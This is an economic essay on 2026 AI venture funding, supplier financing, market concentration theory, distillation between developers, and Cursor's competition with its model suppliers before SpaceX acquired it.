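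Worldwide venture funding totals for the first three quarters range from $679 billion, a Crunchbase figure reported by Huxiu, to $698.3 billion in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), twice as much as a year earlier. AI took almost two-thirds of third-quarter funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

Small rounds still attract about as much money as before, so the giant AI rounds appear to have added to venture funding rather than taken money from other startups. Rounds under $100 million fell from 43.8% of US funding in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. In dollars, they raised about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first six months of 2026. An estimated 5,674 companies raised venture money for the first time in those six months, a pace that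 would make the year a record.

Deal counts vary more between sources. Dominguez reports a 23% fall, and Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026), in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, give a 26% fall for the United States in the first quarter, but PitchBook's count for the first half is about 18% ahead of 2025. PitchBook adds an estimate for deals that are not yet known, which may explain much of the gap. Fritjofsson and Sellers, who are venture investors, agree that the market for smaller rounds remains healthy, though they think startups now need about twice as much revenue to raise money as they did five years ago.

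Traditional venture funds could not have paid for all this. US funds raised only $67 billion from their own investors in 2025, the least in nine years, while startups took in $320 billion, according to NVCA (2026). Anthropic's round in May was almost as large as the funds' total for all of 2025. Much of the rest comes from sovereign wealth funds, stock-market investors and other companies. Huxiu attributes 87.9% of the value of US venture deals in AI to corporate investors. That figure presumably counts the full value of every round that included a corporate investor, so companies' own contributions would be much smaller.

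### When the supplier is also the investor

Many of those corporate investors sell things that AI companies buy. Google has invested in Mirendil and also supplies it with computing power. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has invested in Mirendil and Flapping Airplanes. Dina (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that Nvidia also joined Cisco and Snowflake as a strategic investor in Noeri, a new research company that raised $110 million in November. According to Huxiu, Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026.

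Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer agrees to spend the money on the cloud company's chips over two years. The cash returns to the cloud company, which reports it as $1 billion of revenue. If the chips and power cost it $600 million, it also reports $400 million of profit, and it owns shares it bought for $1 billion. In substance, it has exchanged computing that cost it $600 million to provide for a stake in the developer.

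If the developer succeeds, the investment may be an excellent deal for the cloud company. If it fails, the cloud company writes off its $1 billion stake, and its earlier profit of $400 million reduces the overall loss to $600 million. But for the first two years, the cloud company's accounts look the same as if a customer had spent $1 billion of its own money. When the investor is a chip company, the money returns less directly. The developer pays a cloud company, which buys more chips from the investor, so the connection is harder to see from outside.

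Sellers of expensive equipment have long helped customers pay for it. A carmaker lends to drivers, and the demand for its cars is real because drivers repay the loans from their wages. When a chip supplier invests in an AI developer that buys its chips, the deal is likewise ordinary vendor finance if the developer's own customers will eventually pay for the computing. The deal overstates demand if the developer has no other source of money, or if it buys more chips or pays more for them than it would with unrestricted cash. Investors who value the supplier on its revenue growth may then pay for sales that will vanish when the supplier stops investing.

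Anthropic passes this test. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.7 times its spending on compute, so it could have paid for all of its chips without any supplier's investment. OpenAI does not pass yet, because its compute commitments for 2026 exceed its likely revenue by about $15 billion. Investors have to cover that gap and the company's other costs, though many of them are not suppliers. A neolab without revenue also fails, but neolabs are small customers. The three in the table raised a total of $3.2 billion in their latest rounds, about a third of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter.

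In a January 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined the biggest partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the investments of Amazon and Google in Anthropic. The developers had to spend a large share of the money on their partner's cloud services, so at least part of it returned to the investors as revenue. The cloud companies also gained consultation rights, some control and a share of the developers' revenue. The staff were mainly concerned about competition, and warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, leave other startups short of chips and engineers, and give cloud companies access to sensitive information about potential rivals. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

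A chip that a startup rents from Google with Google's own money is as busy as any other, so Casado's point that no AI chips stand idle does not settle the matter. He added that even the surplus of fibre-optic cable after the 1990s lasted only about four years. Cable laid in 1999 was as good as new in 2003, but AI gets cheaper so quickly that the owner of surplus chips could not wait that long for demand to catch up.

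Borrowing makes such a surplus more dangerous. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England saw growing risks to the financial system from AI debt, and that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank's Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. In the example above, a cloud company that paid for its chips from savings loses $600 million when the developer fails. If it borrowed the money instead, it still has to repay it with interest. A large cloud company could absorb many such losses, but a smaller one whose main customer is a single developer might default as well.

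### Larger funds and smaller slices

At a 5% chance of success, an investor needs 45 projects to have a 90% chance of backing at least one winner. If each costs $1 billion up front, that takes $45 billion. With the $100 million first stage, it would take about $12.6 billion. Either way, financing whole projects requires an enormous fund, and large firms have been getting most of the new money. Five firms raised 73.1% of the money US venture funds collected in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA. New and medium-sized firms still had difficulty raising money in the third quarter, according to NVCA.

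Investors can make as many bets as before by taking a smaller part of each round. Kleiner Perkins invested in all three neolabs in the table. Discovery Loop's round included five venture firms, Alphabet and more than 200 individuals. But someone who owns a fraction of a percent has little influence over how the company spends the money and no power to stop it. The protection Gompers described depends on somebody having both the information and the authority to act on it.

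Investors may have made reasonable bets even if some of these companies fail. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf examined startups that received their first venture funding between 1984 and 2004. Those funded in boom years failed more often, but the ones that went public did so at higher valuations, and their patents were cited more. Investors seem to try stranger ideas when money is plentiful. However, those startups had far smaller budgets than these AI companies, so each failure wasted much less money.

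### Dependence on the next round

A neolab with $1 billion and expensive chips may need more money within a year or two. By then it has little to show new investors except its research. PitchBook and NVCA point out that the time between rounds has shortened, which leaves little time to recover from a bad result. A company that misses expectations may have to accept a down round, selling shares at a lower price than in the previous round. Existing owners then give up more of the company for the same money, and employees' shares may lose much of their value just when rivals are trying to hire them.

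When a company doesn't raise another round, its shares can end up selling at a steep discount. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports a 59.1% discount on shares in companies that last raised money in 2021, during the last boom. If that is relative to the 2021 price, a share that cost $100 then would sell for about $41 now. Most of those companies at least had products and customers.

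A sale to a larger company can limit investors' losses. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that competition among potential buyers lowers financing risk, because a startup with good technology can find a buyer even when venture money is unavailable. This may be one reason investors fund neolabs at all. But the most likely buyers are the same large technology companies that supply the chips and invest in the rounds. If those companies ran into trouble, neolabs could lose suppliers, investors and potential buyers at the same time.

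Founders may also leave before the money runs out. Casado said he could not recall so large a fraction of founders moving, except perhaps in the early days of the chip industry. Many want to build AGI more than they want to build a particular company, so they may go wherever they think it will be built first. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in mid-2025. Its $5 billion round a year later suggests investors cared more about Sutskever, who stayed.

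In the worked example, a one-in-five chance that the key people leave and the project collapses would reduce the expected gain from $2 billion to $1.6 billion. Investors usually require founders to earn their shares over several years, but at current prices for talent this does little to keep them from leaving. Wang mentioned an offer of $5 billion to one person. A founder who owns a fifth of a $6 billion company has $1.2 billion on paper, and could give up all of it for an offer that size and still come out far ahead.

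## Whether the ability to raise money is a moat

The strongest version of the fifth premise describes a company that uses each funding round to grow, then uses that growth to raise three times as much in the next. Casado told Latent Space that a developer that could keep this up would outspend everyone building on its models. By the same reasoning, it should also outspend rival developers. But he also described a future in which this reasoning fails because other models catch up soon after each release, and a developer stays ahead only as long as it can fund the next one. He said nobody knows which future is right.

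Wang recalled that the market had often seemed to settle. GPT-4 was the best model for nine or ten months. Around March 2024, a new open-source model with leading benchmark results seemed to appear every day. By early 2026, the industry looked like an oligopoly, with a few developers far ahead of everyone else.

### What a rival with equal funds could copy

One way to test whether an advantage is a moat is to ask whether a rival with just as much money could copy it. Cash fails this test, because a developer with $10 billion loses its financial advantage over one with $1 billion if the second company raises another $9 billion.

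The ability to raise more money is harder to copy than the money a company already has. Two developers may each have $10 billion today, but investors would give only one of them $30 billion next year, because they trust its founders or like its growth. That trust depends on results, so it can enlarge an existing lead but can also disappear after one bad model, just when the company needs it.

Economies of scale come from spreading a fixed cost over more customers. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each spends $10 billion a year on research and training plus 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers. One sells $40 billion a year and makes $24 billion after these costs. The other sells $10 billion and loses $1.5 billion. The second developer has paid for an equally good model but still has to win more customers. Investors can cover its losses while it tries, so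 scale protects the larger company only if they stop before it succeeds.

A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as others join, as with telephones. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the market for AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) consider this effect much weaker for chatbots than for social networks, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. Users also supply training data, but that data is not the main source of better models. If each extra batch of data helps less than the last, a smaller company may gain more from a new batch than a larger company would.

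Korinek and Vipra take two other advantages more seriously. Users often stay with a product out of habit, and a developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster. This "intelligence feedback loop" could in principle make a small lead permanent. A rival with equal funds could not buy the internal model if its owner kept it private. It is unclear how strong the loop is today, because Anthropic has kept most of METR's best evidence private.

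### Why a growing market may have room for only a few developers

The best theoretical support for the premise comes from the economist John Sutton. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he tried to explain why some industries stay concentrated even when their markets become very large. His explanation depends on sunk costs, which a company cannot recover if it fails.

Technology fixes some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. In a simple model, customers spend a total of *S*, and each of *N* equal firms earns *S*/*N*² before paying a fixed entry cost *F*. Firms keep entering until there is no profit left:

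*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

If *F* is $1 billion and the market grows from $25 billion to $100 billion, the number of firms doubles from 5 to 10.

Companies choose other sunk costs themselves, such as advertising and research, and Sutton called these endogenous. When the market grows, each firm can earn more by having a better product, so all of them spend more on quality. In a standard version of his model, the number of firms then follows from:

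(*N* − 1)² ÷ *N* = γ/2

Here γ is the percentage by which a firm must raise its spending to improve quality by 1%. The formula does not include market size. If the market quadruples, every firm spends four times as much on quality, which leaves no room for new firms. The market supports between two and three firms when γ is 2, and almost six when γ is 8.

For AI, γ would depend on how much customers value a better model. Under the older scaling estimates, a 1% improvement in the inverse of the reducible loss takes about 6.5% more compute. The formula would then give about five developers if customers valued models in proportion to that inverse, and only three if they valued them in proportion to its square. Nobody has measured how customers value better models, so these numbers only illustrate how a huge market could have a handful of suppliers.

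In soft drinks, for example, Coke and Pepsi escalated their advertising in the mid-1970s (Zitz, *Coke & Pepsi*). Their combined market share rose from 54.4% in 1970 to 73.2% in 1995, at the expense of smaller competitors. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) tested Sutton's theory across many markets and confirmed most of it. Market growth reduced concentration less where companies competed through advertising or research.

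Sunk costs can also keep more companies in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs, probably because a company with an expensive plant keeps operating as long as sales cover its running costs. When some AI models are clearly better than others, they are more like branded products than bulk chemicals. Once several are equally good, developers that have already paid for them have a similar reason to keep selling, which pushes down every developer's prices.

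Sutton's theory explains why a market may have few firms, but not why any particular firm should remain one of them. It also doesn't imply that those firms make large profits. In the formula, they spend whatever they earn competing on quality, so the barrier that keeps other firms out does not protect them from one another.

Korinek and Vipra apply similar reasoning to AI. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year. In a market of fixed size, such growth would reduce how many developers can survive and push the industry towards a natural monopoly. But better models also enlarge the market, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. At Anthropic, revenue has since grown much faster than spending on compute.

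They also described 2024 prices as barely covering the cost of running the models. Anthropic now charges far more than what its models cost to run and spends much of the difference on research, which looks more like Sutton's competition in quality than a price war.

### A funding race in numbers

Suppose two developers each start with $1 billion and spend the same share of every round on compute for their next model. The leader's funding triples each round, and the rival's doubles. The last column uses the older scaling estimates.

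| | Leader raises | Rival raises | Ratio | Leader's reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 | the same |
| One round later | $3 billion | $2 billion | 1.5 | 6% lower |
| Two rounds later | $9 billion | $4 billion | 2.3 | 12% lower |
| Three rounds later | $27 billion | $8 billion | 3.4 | 17% lower |
| Four rounds later | $81 billion | $16 billion | 5.1 | 22% lower |

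The leader has raised $121 billion in total and the rival $31 billion. For the extra $90 billion, the leader gets a model with about a fifth less reducible loss, or a quarter less under the newer estimates. By Mertens and colleagues' estimates, the leader would score about 64% on a hard exam if the rival scored 50%, and 94% if the rival scored 90%. Efficiency varies 41-fold among major developers' models, so the rival could make up a fivefold gap by training its model more efficiently.

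The rival could also wait. Mertens and colleagues' figure for progress shared by the whole field works out at about 2.3-fold a year. If rounds come a year apart, the rival's next $32 billion would achieve what $74 billion achieved a year earlier, close to the leader's $81 billion. The leader's extra money gives it a head start of slightly more than a year. To keep extending that lead, it now has to raise $243 billion.

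Whether the head start wins customers depends on the job. In the earlier example of a four-hour programming job, an attempt with a 40% chance of success was worth $90 and one with a 25% chance was worth nothing, so a leader with that advantage gets all the business. Later models from the leader and its rival might succeed 90% and 85% of the time, which makes their attempts worth $390 and $360. If the rival then charges $20, the leader can charge at most $50 before customers leave, so its lead is worth only $30 a job.

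A small lead is therefore most valuable on work that models can only just do. It also matters where mistakes are very expensive, or where switching is so easy that customers all use whichever model is slightly better. In that last case, though, the leader can lose them all at the next release. When Korinek and Vipra looked at a popular ranking in November 2024, users preferred the top model to the fourth-placed one only 58% of the time, so most would have lost little by using the cheaper one.

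### Well-funded companies that fell behind

OpenAI is the clearest example of a better-funded company losing its lead to a rival. It had a six-year head start on Anthropic, whose founders had worked there. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69% of the generative AI market, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper. OpenAI spent nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, and it closed a $122 billion round in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's the next quarter, by more than their different accounting methods can explain.

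A developer needed billions of dollars to compete, but having the most money did not decide the outcome. Anthropic had plenty of money, but by the end of June 2026 it had spent only about $9 billion more than it had earned, less than OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in a single quarter. Anthropic's largest funding rounds came after its success with programming tools, so they cannot have caused that success.

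Meta's advertising business could pay for its chips, so the company did not need to persuade investors. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta came late to language models and gave its Llama models away, partly because it didn't depend on selling them. It spent heavily on chips and researchers, but its models were still well behind the frontier in August 2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looked at first like evidence that money is enough. Its Grok-2 model reached the top three in that November 2024 ranking within 17 months of the company's founding. For Korinek and Vipra, this showed how open the market was to anyone willing to spend the necessary amount. But an entrant who can buy a place near the top shows that money gets a company in, and equally that the companies already there are not safe.

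xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Its capital spending on AI had been $12.7 billion in 2025 and was another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as INDmoney's *How SpaceX's AI Problem Became A $26B Google and Anthropic Deal* reports. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, though SpaceX's equipment will last for several years. The money did not keep xAI near the frontier.

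Some of the reasons were technical. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI had trouble connecting Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, to two others more than ten miles away. The site had ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations. Other reasons were human. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 eight co-founders had left and fewer than five people worked on pretraining, down from more than 20 a year earlier. xAI had also accidentally deleted important training data. Casado's argument allows for a team that small with billions of dollars of chips, but at xAI it was a sign of trouble.

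That month, SpaceX began renting the spare capacity to Anthropic. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can withdraw with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google signed a similar contract in June for $920 million a month. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a later New York Times report that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute each month in the third quarter.

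Musk reportedly told staff that earnings per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that he also renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". But SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in August, and *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a meeting at which Musk apparently told Cursor's staff that they were his way of catching up.

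SpaceX's chip rental business has gone well. Its AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, almost triple the second quarter's (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The original Anthropic contract would account for about half of the third-quarter revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that the value lies in the infrastructure, because if Grok were the moat, Anthropic would be the company least likely to rent the servers behind it.

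The lease also weakens Sutton's argument as it applies to AI. If a developer can rent its data centre to a competitor after a failure, much of the cost was never sunk, and entering the market is less risky than it looks. But a developer can count on finding a tenant only while chips are scarce. In a slump, SpaceX would be competing for tenants with every other owner.

### Companies that could not keep up

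Deals involving three startups are better evidence for the premise. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, an AI agent developer, and Google made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and think the rising cost of competing at the frontier played an important part in them.

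Rising costs made it hard for all three startups to keep up. When spending on a frontier model triples every year, enough money for three models this year pays for only one next year, so a startup has to raise again almost immediately. The companies that took over these teams were among the richest in the world. A small developer that could not keep raising money could not keep competing, even with well-known researchers and, in Character.AI's case, a popular product.

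However, Anthropic was also a young startup at the time, and it raised the money. These cases show that investors eliminate some companies between rounds, but not that the best-funded survivor beats the others.

The Japanese investment group SoftBank tried a similar strategy before the AI boom. Its Vision Fund, launched in 2017 with almost $100 billion, gave favoured companies enough to outspend their competitors. SoftBank put more than $10 billion into WeWork, which leased offices, refurbished them and rented out desks. WeWork's valuation reached $47 billion in January 2019, but it withdrew its planned share sale that September and went bankrupt in 2023. The growth SoftBank funded gave WeWork almost no lasting advantage, because anyone with money could lease an office and a tenant in London gained little from WeWork's offices in São Paulo.

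Uber had more to protect, because extra drivers in a city shorten the wait for passengers, which attracts more passengers and then more drivers. But many people also used competing apps, and competitors could raise money too. SoftBank itself backed Didi in China, Grab in Southeast Asia and Ola in India. Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 and its Southeast Asian one to Grab in 2018. It survived as a large company, but Lyft also survived, and Uber made its first annual operating profit only in 2023.

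Wang thinks the AI boom is different because developers invest in research rather than in sales and marketing. A better model is more useful than a discounted taxi ride, and some of the knowledge behind it lasts. But if competitors match the model within months, most of the advantage disappears almost as quickly as one bought with discounts, and the developer has to pay to regain it.

### Catching up by copying

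DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by a hedge fund founder, is the best-known case of a company reaching the frontier with much less money. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excluded research and earlier experiments. If the final run made up 10% to 23% of research compute, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million in total, far less than the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

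At the current pace of progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, DeepSeek-R1 was about two and a half months behind the best model when it came out in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four and a half months behind in July 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot are known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so other companies can build on them without paying for the original training. The real gaps may be larger, because followers can aim at published tests and the leaders may have stronger models they have not released.

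Followers can catch up cheaply partly because they know what works. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile, so DeepSeek did not have to discover this itself. Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, and published papers save others the cost of failed experiments.

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A million worked answers of 2,000 tokens each contain 2 billion tokens. At Anthropic's price of $20 per million tokens written, they would cost $40,000, plus a little for the questions. For that price, the developer gets some of the benefit of research that cost billions. But it still has to train a capable model first, and the answers improve that model mainly on the kinds of question the developer asked.

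OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning, but said the web pages in its training data probably included some AI-written text. American companies also train on competitors' outputs. Huxiu reports that xAI spent months training a coding model on Claude's answers. After Anthropic cut off its access, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary until at least mid-May 2026, when SpaceX was already renting a data centre to Anthropic. Musk had previously acknowledged that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and said the practice was common.

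In this episode, a determined company could still get the answers after Anthropic had tried to stop it, so blocking distillation is difficult. But xAI had the answers, the chips and the money, and still fell behind. Copying seems to help a strong team stay close to the frontier more than it helps a weak one get there.

Imitators also depend on the leader to keep training better models. If it stopped, they would soon have nothing left to copy and would have to pay for their own discoveries. Copying can therefore limit how long a leader profits from its work, but followers cannot overtake the leader by copying alone.

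Even a lead of a few months can be lucrative. In the earlier example of a model whose price falls 13-fold a year, the owner collects about 60% of the model's lifetime revenue in the first four and a half months. A leader could therefore earn most of its model's revenue before a copy arrives, but only if it has enough chips to serve everyone who wants the model while it is still the best.

### Chips and customers

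Access to chips is one advantage that a rival with equal funds may be unable to copy quickly. Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it counted subscribers' usage more heavily at busy hours. Alderson (2026) points out in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Anthropic was limiting customers while Google and OpenAI were competing for them. Money alone had not solved the shortage, because Anthropic also needed to find someone with a working data centre to spare.

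Google's contract with SpaceX covers about 110,000 chips and related equipment for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00, but SpaceX's chips are presumably much more powerful than the ones in their estimates, so the prices are not directly comparable. Google agreed to pay a competitor for more chips even though it designs its own AI chips and owns data centres around the world.

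Long contracts can turn early fundraising into a more lasting advantage. Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments reserves capacity that other developers might have wanted, some of it for many years. A newcomer that raises the same amount in 2027 may have to wait for chips or pay a premium, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Suppliers prefer customers who look certain to pay, so a company's reputation with investors can also help it get chips.

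This protection is incomplete. Anthropic rents some of its capacity from SpaceX, a competitor, and Musk has described the arrangement as short-term. Smaller companies can also rent from SpaceX. Reflection AI, a neolab, agreed to pay it $150 million a month through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). The $2 billion that Reflection raised in 2025 would cover 13 months of that rent. Reflection can get chips without being the richest developer, but it will need much more money from investors or customers to keep them.

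Customers can also stay after a model stops being the best. Businesses build procedures around a model whose behavior they know, and ChatGPT has kept its large audience even though competitors have often matched or beaten its models. But OpenAI's early dominance did not stop businesses from spending tens of billions of dollars with Anthropic, and Anthropic's customers are just as free to leave.

A developer's cash reserves would protect it most if investors stopped funding AI, because rivals could no longer raise as much. While funding is plentiful, a rival can raise enough to train a similar model. Anthropic has enough cash and credit to survive a bad year, while a neolab with $1 billion that paid the same rent as Reflection would run out of money in less than seven months. OpenAI is losing so much money that it would have to cut spending sharply unless it also had large reserves. Anthropic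 could then hire researchers from these rivals and take over their chip contracts. But it would still have to compete with Google and Meta, which can pay for research with profits from their other businesses.

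## Whether model developers will take the business of the companies that build on them

Application companies buy the most important part of their product from suppliers that may also want their customers. Casado told Latent Space in February 2026 that if Anthropic could raise three times as much money in each new round, it could probably raise more than all the companies that build on its models combined, and then expand past them. He called this "a very open question". His firm's summary of the interview, a16z's *AI’s Capital Flywheel* (2026), is less cautious and treats raising more than everyone else as something developers can do.

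The conjecture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can raise more than all its application companies combined.
2. It can turn that money into competing products without waiting for engineers.
3. Its general models can do the specialised tasks.
4. It therefore takes the application companies' customers.

### Money, products and customers

Funding figures support the premise about raising money. AI companies in the United States raised about $355 billion in the first half of 2026. If six giant rounds totaling about $261 billion all went to AI companies, every other AI startup in the country, including those that make chips or train models, shared about $94 billion, less than OpenAI raised in a single round.

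But application companies can also spend their revenue, and some have rich owners. SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, spent $19.6 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, as Gerut reports. That is about twice what Anthropic spent on compute, though SpaceX's figure includes rockets and satellites.

A developer's total budget is also a poor guide to how much it can spend in any one market. Suppose it has $60 billion and needs 90% of that to keep up with rival developers. If it divides the remaining $6 billion among 100 kinds of application, each gets $60 million, and a specialist with $100 million can outspend it. The developer avoids this problem only if one model gets better at all 100 jobs at once. Casado said that a developer with enough money would consume its customers "whether I'm AGI or not", but his claim seems to depend on general models being good at specialised work.

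Casado has some evidence that general models beat specialised ones. He programs every day, and he noticed that much of his conversation with the model was about other things, such as compliance or computing history. He said that none of the specialised coding models he had seen had worked. One of the hosts disagreed, because he expected OpenAI to keep releasing separate coding versions of its models. Wang doubted that general models always win, because OpenAI or Google DeepMind would then be first at everything. She thought ElevenLabs, for example, still led in AI voices although many other audio models had come out. She also thought that for some tasks a slightly better model no longer helps much, so most of the value comes from services and from fitting the product to the customer.

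Model developers have had mixed results turning money into products. Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue about a year after its launch, so a developer can build a large application business quickly. xAI also had chips and money, but its owner paid $60 billion for another company's coding product.

A developer also doesn't automatically gain by competing with its customers. Suppose an application company charges a user $100 and spends $50 of it on tokens that cost the developer $15 to produce. The developer makes $35, a gross margin of 70%, which is within the 60% to 80% that Casado gave for such sales. If the developer wins that user at the same price, it makes $85, a gain of $50. But if the application company responds by moving its other users to a rival's models, the developer loses $35 on each of them. It therefore gains overall only if it wins more than 0.7 users for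 each one it loses to a rival. If selling directly costs $30 per user, it has to win more than 1.75. The threat to application companies is therefore greatest where a developer can sell cheaply to people who already use its products, such as programmers, and smaller where each sale takes months of meetings.

### Casado's two futures

In one of the futures Casado described to Latent Space, models generalise so well that a developer only has to spend three times as much on training and the result "consumes" everything built on top. A few companies then supply almost everything. In the other, rival models catch up soon after each release, the market is practically unlimited, and people rewrite software in many specialised forms. Several measurements would help to tell the two apart:

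| | A few general models absorb the rest | A fragmented market |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals after a new release | stay well behind | catch up within months |
| Specialised models | lose to the next general model | stay better or cheaper at their task |
| Developers' sales | shift to their own applications | still come largely from other companies' products |
| Application companies' gross margins | shrink as suppliers compete with them | grow as they move work to cheaper models |

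Rivals currently catch up fast enough to favour fragmentation. The best-known followers have been two to five months behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. There is less evidence on the rest of the table. Claude Code brought in only about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February 2026, but nobody outside the company has figures covering a long enough period to show a trend.

By August 2026 Casado expected something in between. According to The AI Corner, he guessed that the big developers would get 80% of the money spent on models, while open-source and smaller models would process 60% of the tokens. The big developers' tokens would then cost six times as much on average as everyone else's. That would be a good business for the developers, but would still leave application companies with plenty of cheap models to build on.

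Casado also told Latent Space that the market may fragment again if developers can no longer raise the money for their next model.

### Cursor's growth and its suppliers

The best test so far is Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, which four MIT students founded in 2022. *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?* (Au Yeung, 2025) reported that Anysphere was losing money and relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were also competing with it for programmers. Newcomer, a venture capital newsletter, called Anthropic Cursor's fiercest competitor.

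The company's growth was extraordinary even so:

| | Run-rate revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $0.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| June 2025 | over $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $29.3 billion |
| March–April 2026 | $2.7 billion | $50 billion, in talks |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | $60 billion |

Cursor was at a price disadvantage when competing with its own suppliers. Suppose a programmer uses tokens with a list price of $1,000 in a month, and the developer's cost of running the model is 15% of that, which is roughly Anthropic's average. If Anthropic sells this programmer a $200 subscription, it makes $50. If Cursor sells the same programmer a $200 plan and pays list price for the tokens, it loses $800. With a 40% discount, it would still lose $400. Few users consume this much, but in the interview that The AI Corner summarised, Casado said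 that the heaviest 5% of users account for most of the losses on subscriptions.

Cursor tried to pass these costs on to customers in June 2025. It replaced request limits with a token allowance, so that a $20 plan bought about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Some customers used up their allowance after a few prompts and got unexpected bills. The chief executive apologised and offered refunds, according to the job site Simplify.

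The change did not make Cursor profitable. The Information reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was −23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Cursor was spending $1.23 to serve customers for every dollar they paid, not counting salaries or research. By April the margin was slightly positive. Sacra attributes the improvement to Cursor's own models and its practice of sending easier work to cheaper models. Cursor was making money on large companies' accounts but still losing it on individual programmers' accounts.

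That improvement should be interpreted with care, because The Information also names Cursor as a startup that books part of its inference spending as marketing. Suppose a company takes in $100 and spends $95 on tokens for paying users and $25 on tokens for people trying the product. Its gross margin is −20% if it counts all the tokens and 5% if it books the trial use as marketing, but it loses $20 either way.

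### Cursor's own models and its sale to SpaceX

Cursor began training its own models, called Composer, to depend less on its suppliers, and released the first in late 2025. It scaled up reinforcement learning more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5 and added further pretraining for Composer 2, according to a company blog post quoted in *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for $60B*. Composer 2 started from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, so Cursor did not pay for all of the pretraining itself. Anthropic's Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025, and Cursor's management declared a state of emergency and prioritized its own model, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*.

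By mid-April 2026 Cursor was in talks to raise at least $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, with Andreessen Horowitz expected to be among the lead investors. On 19 April SpaceX obtained an exclusive option to buy the company, according to the merger agreement cited in Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, and the two companies announced it two days later. SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion, and had until 30 days after its own share sale to decide. ABI Research describes the $10 billion as a break-up fee. In the meantime Cursor could train Composer 2.5 on SpaceX's Colossus cluster.

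*SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that SpaceX listed its shares in June and signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor on 16 June. SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares. Quartz (2026) explains that the number of shares was based on a seven-day average of their price. The deal closed on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

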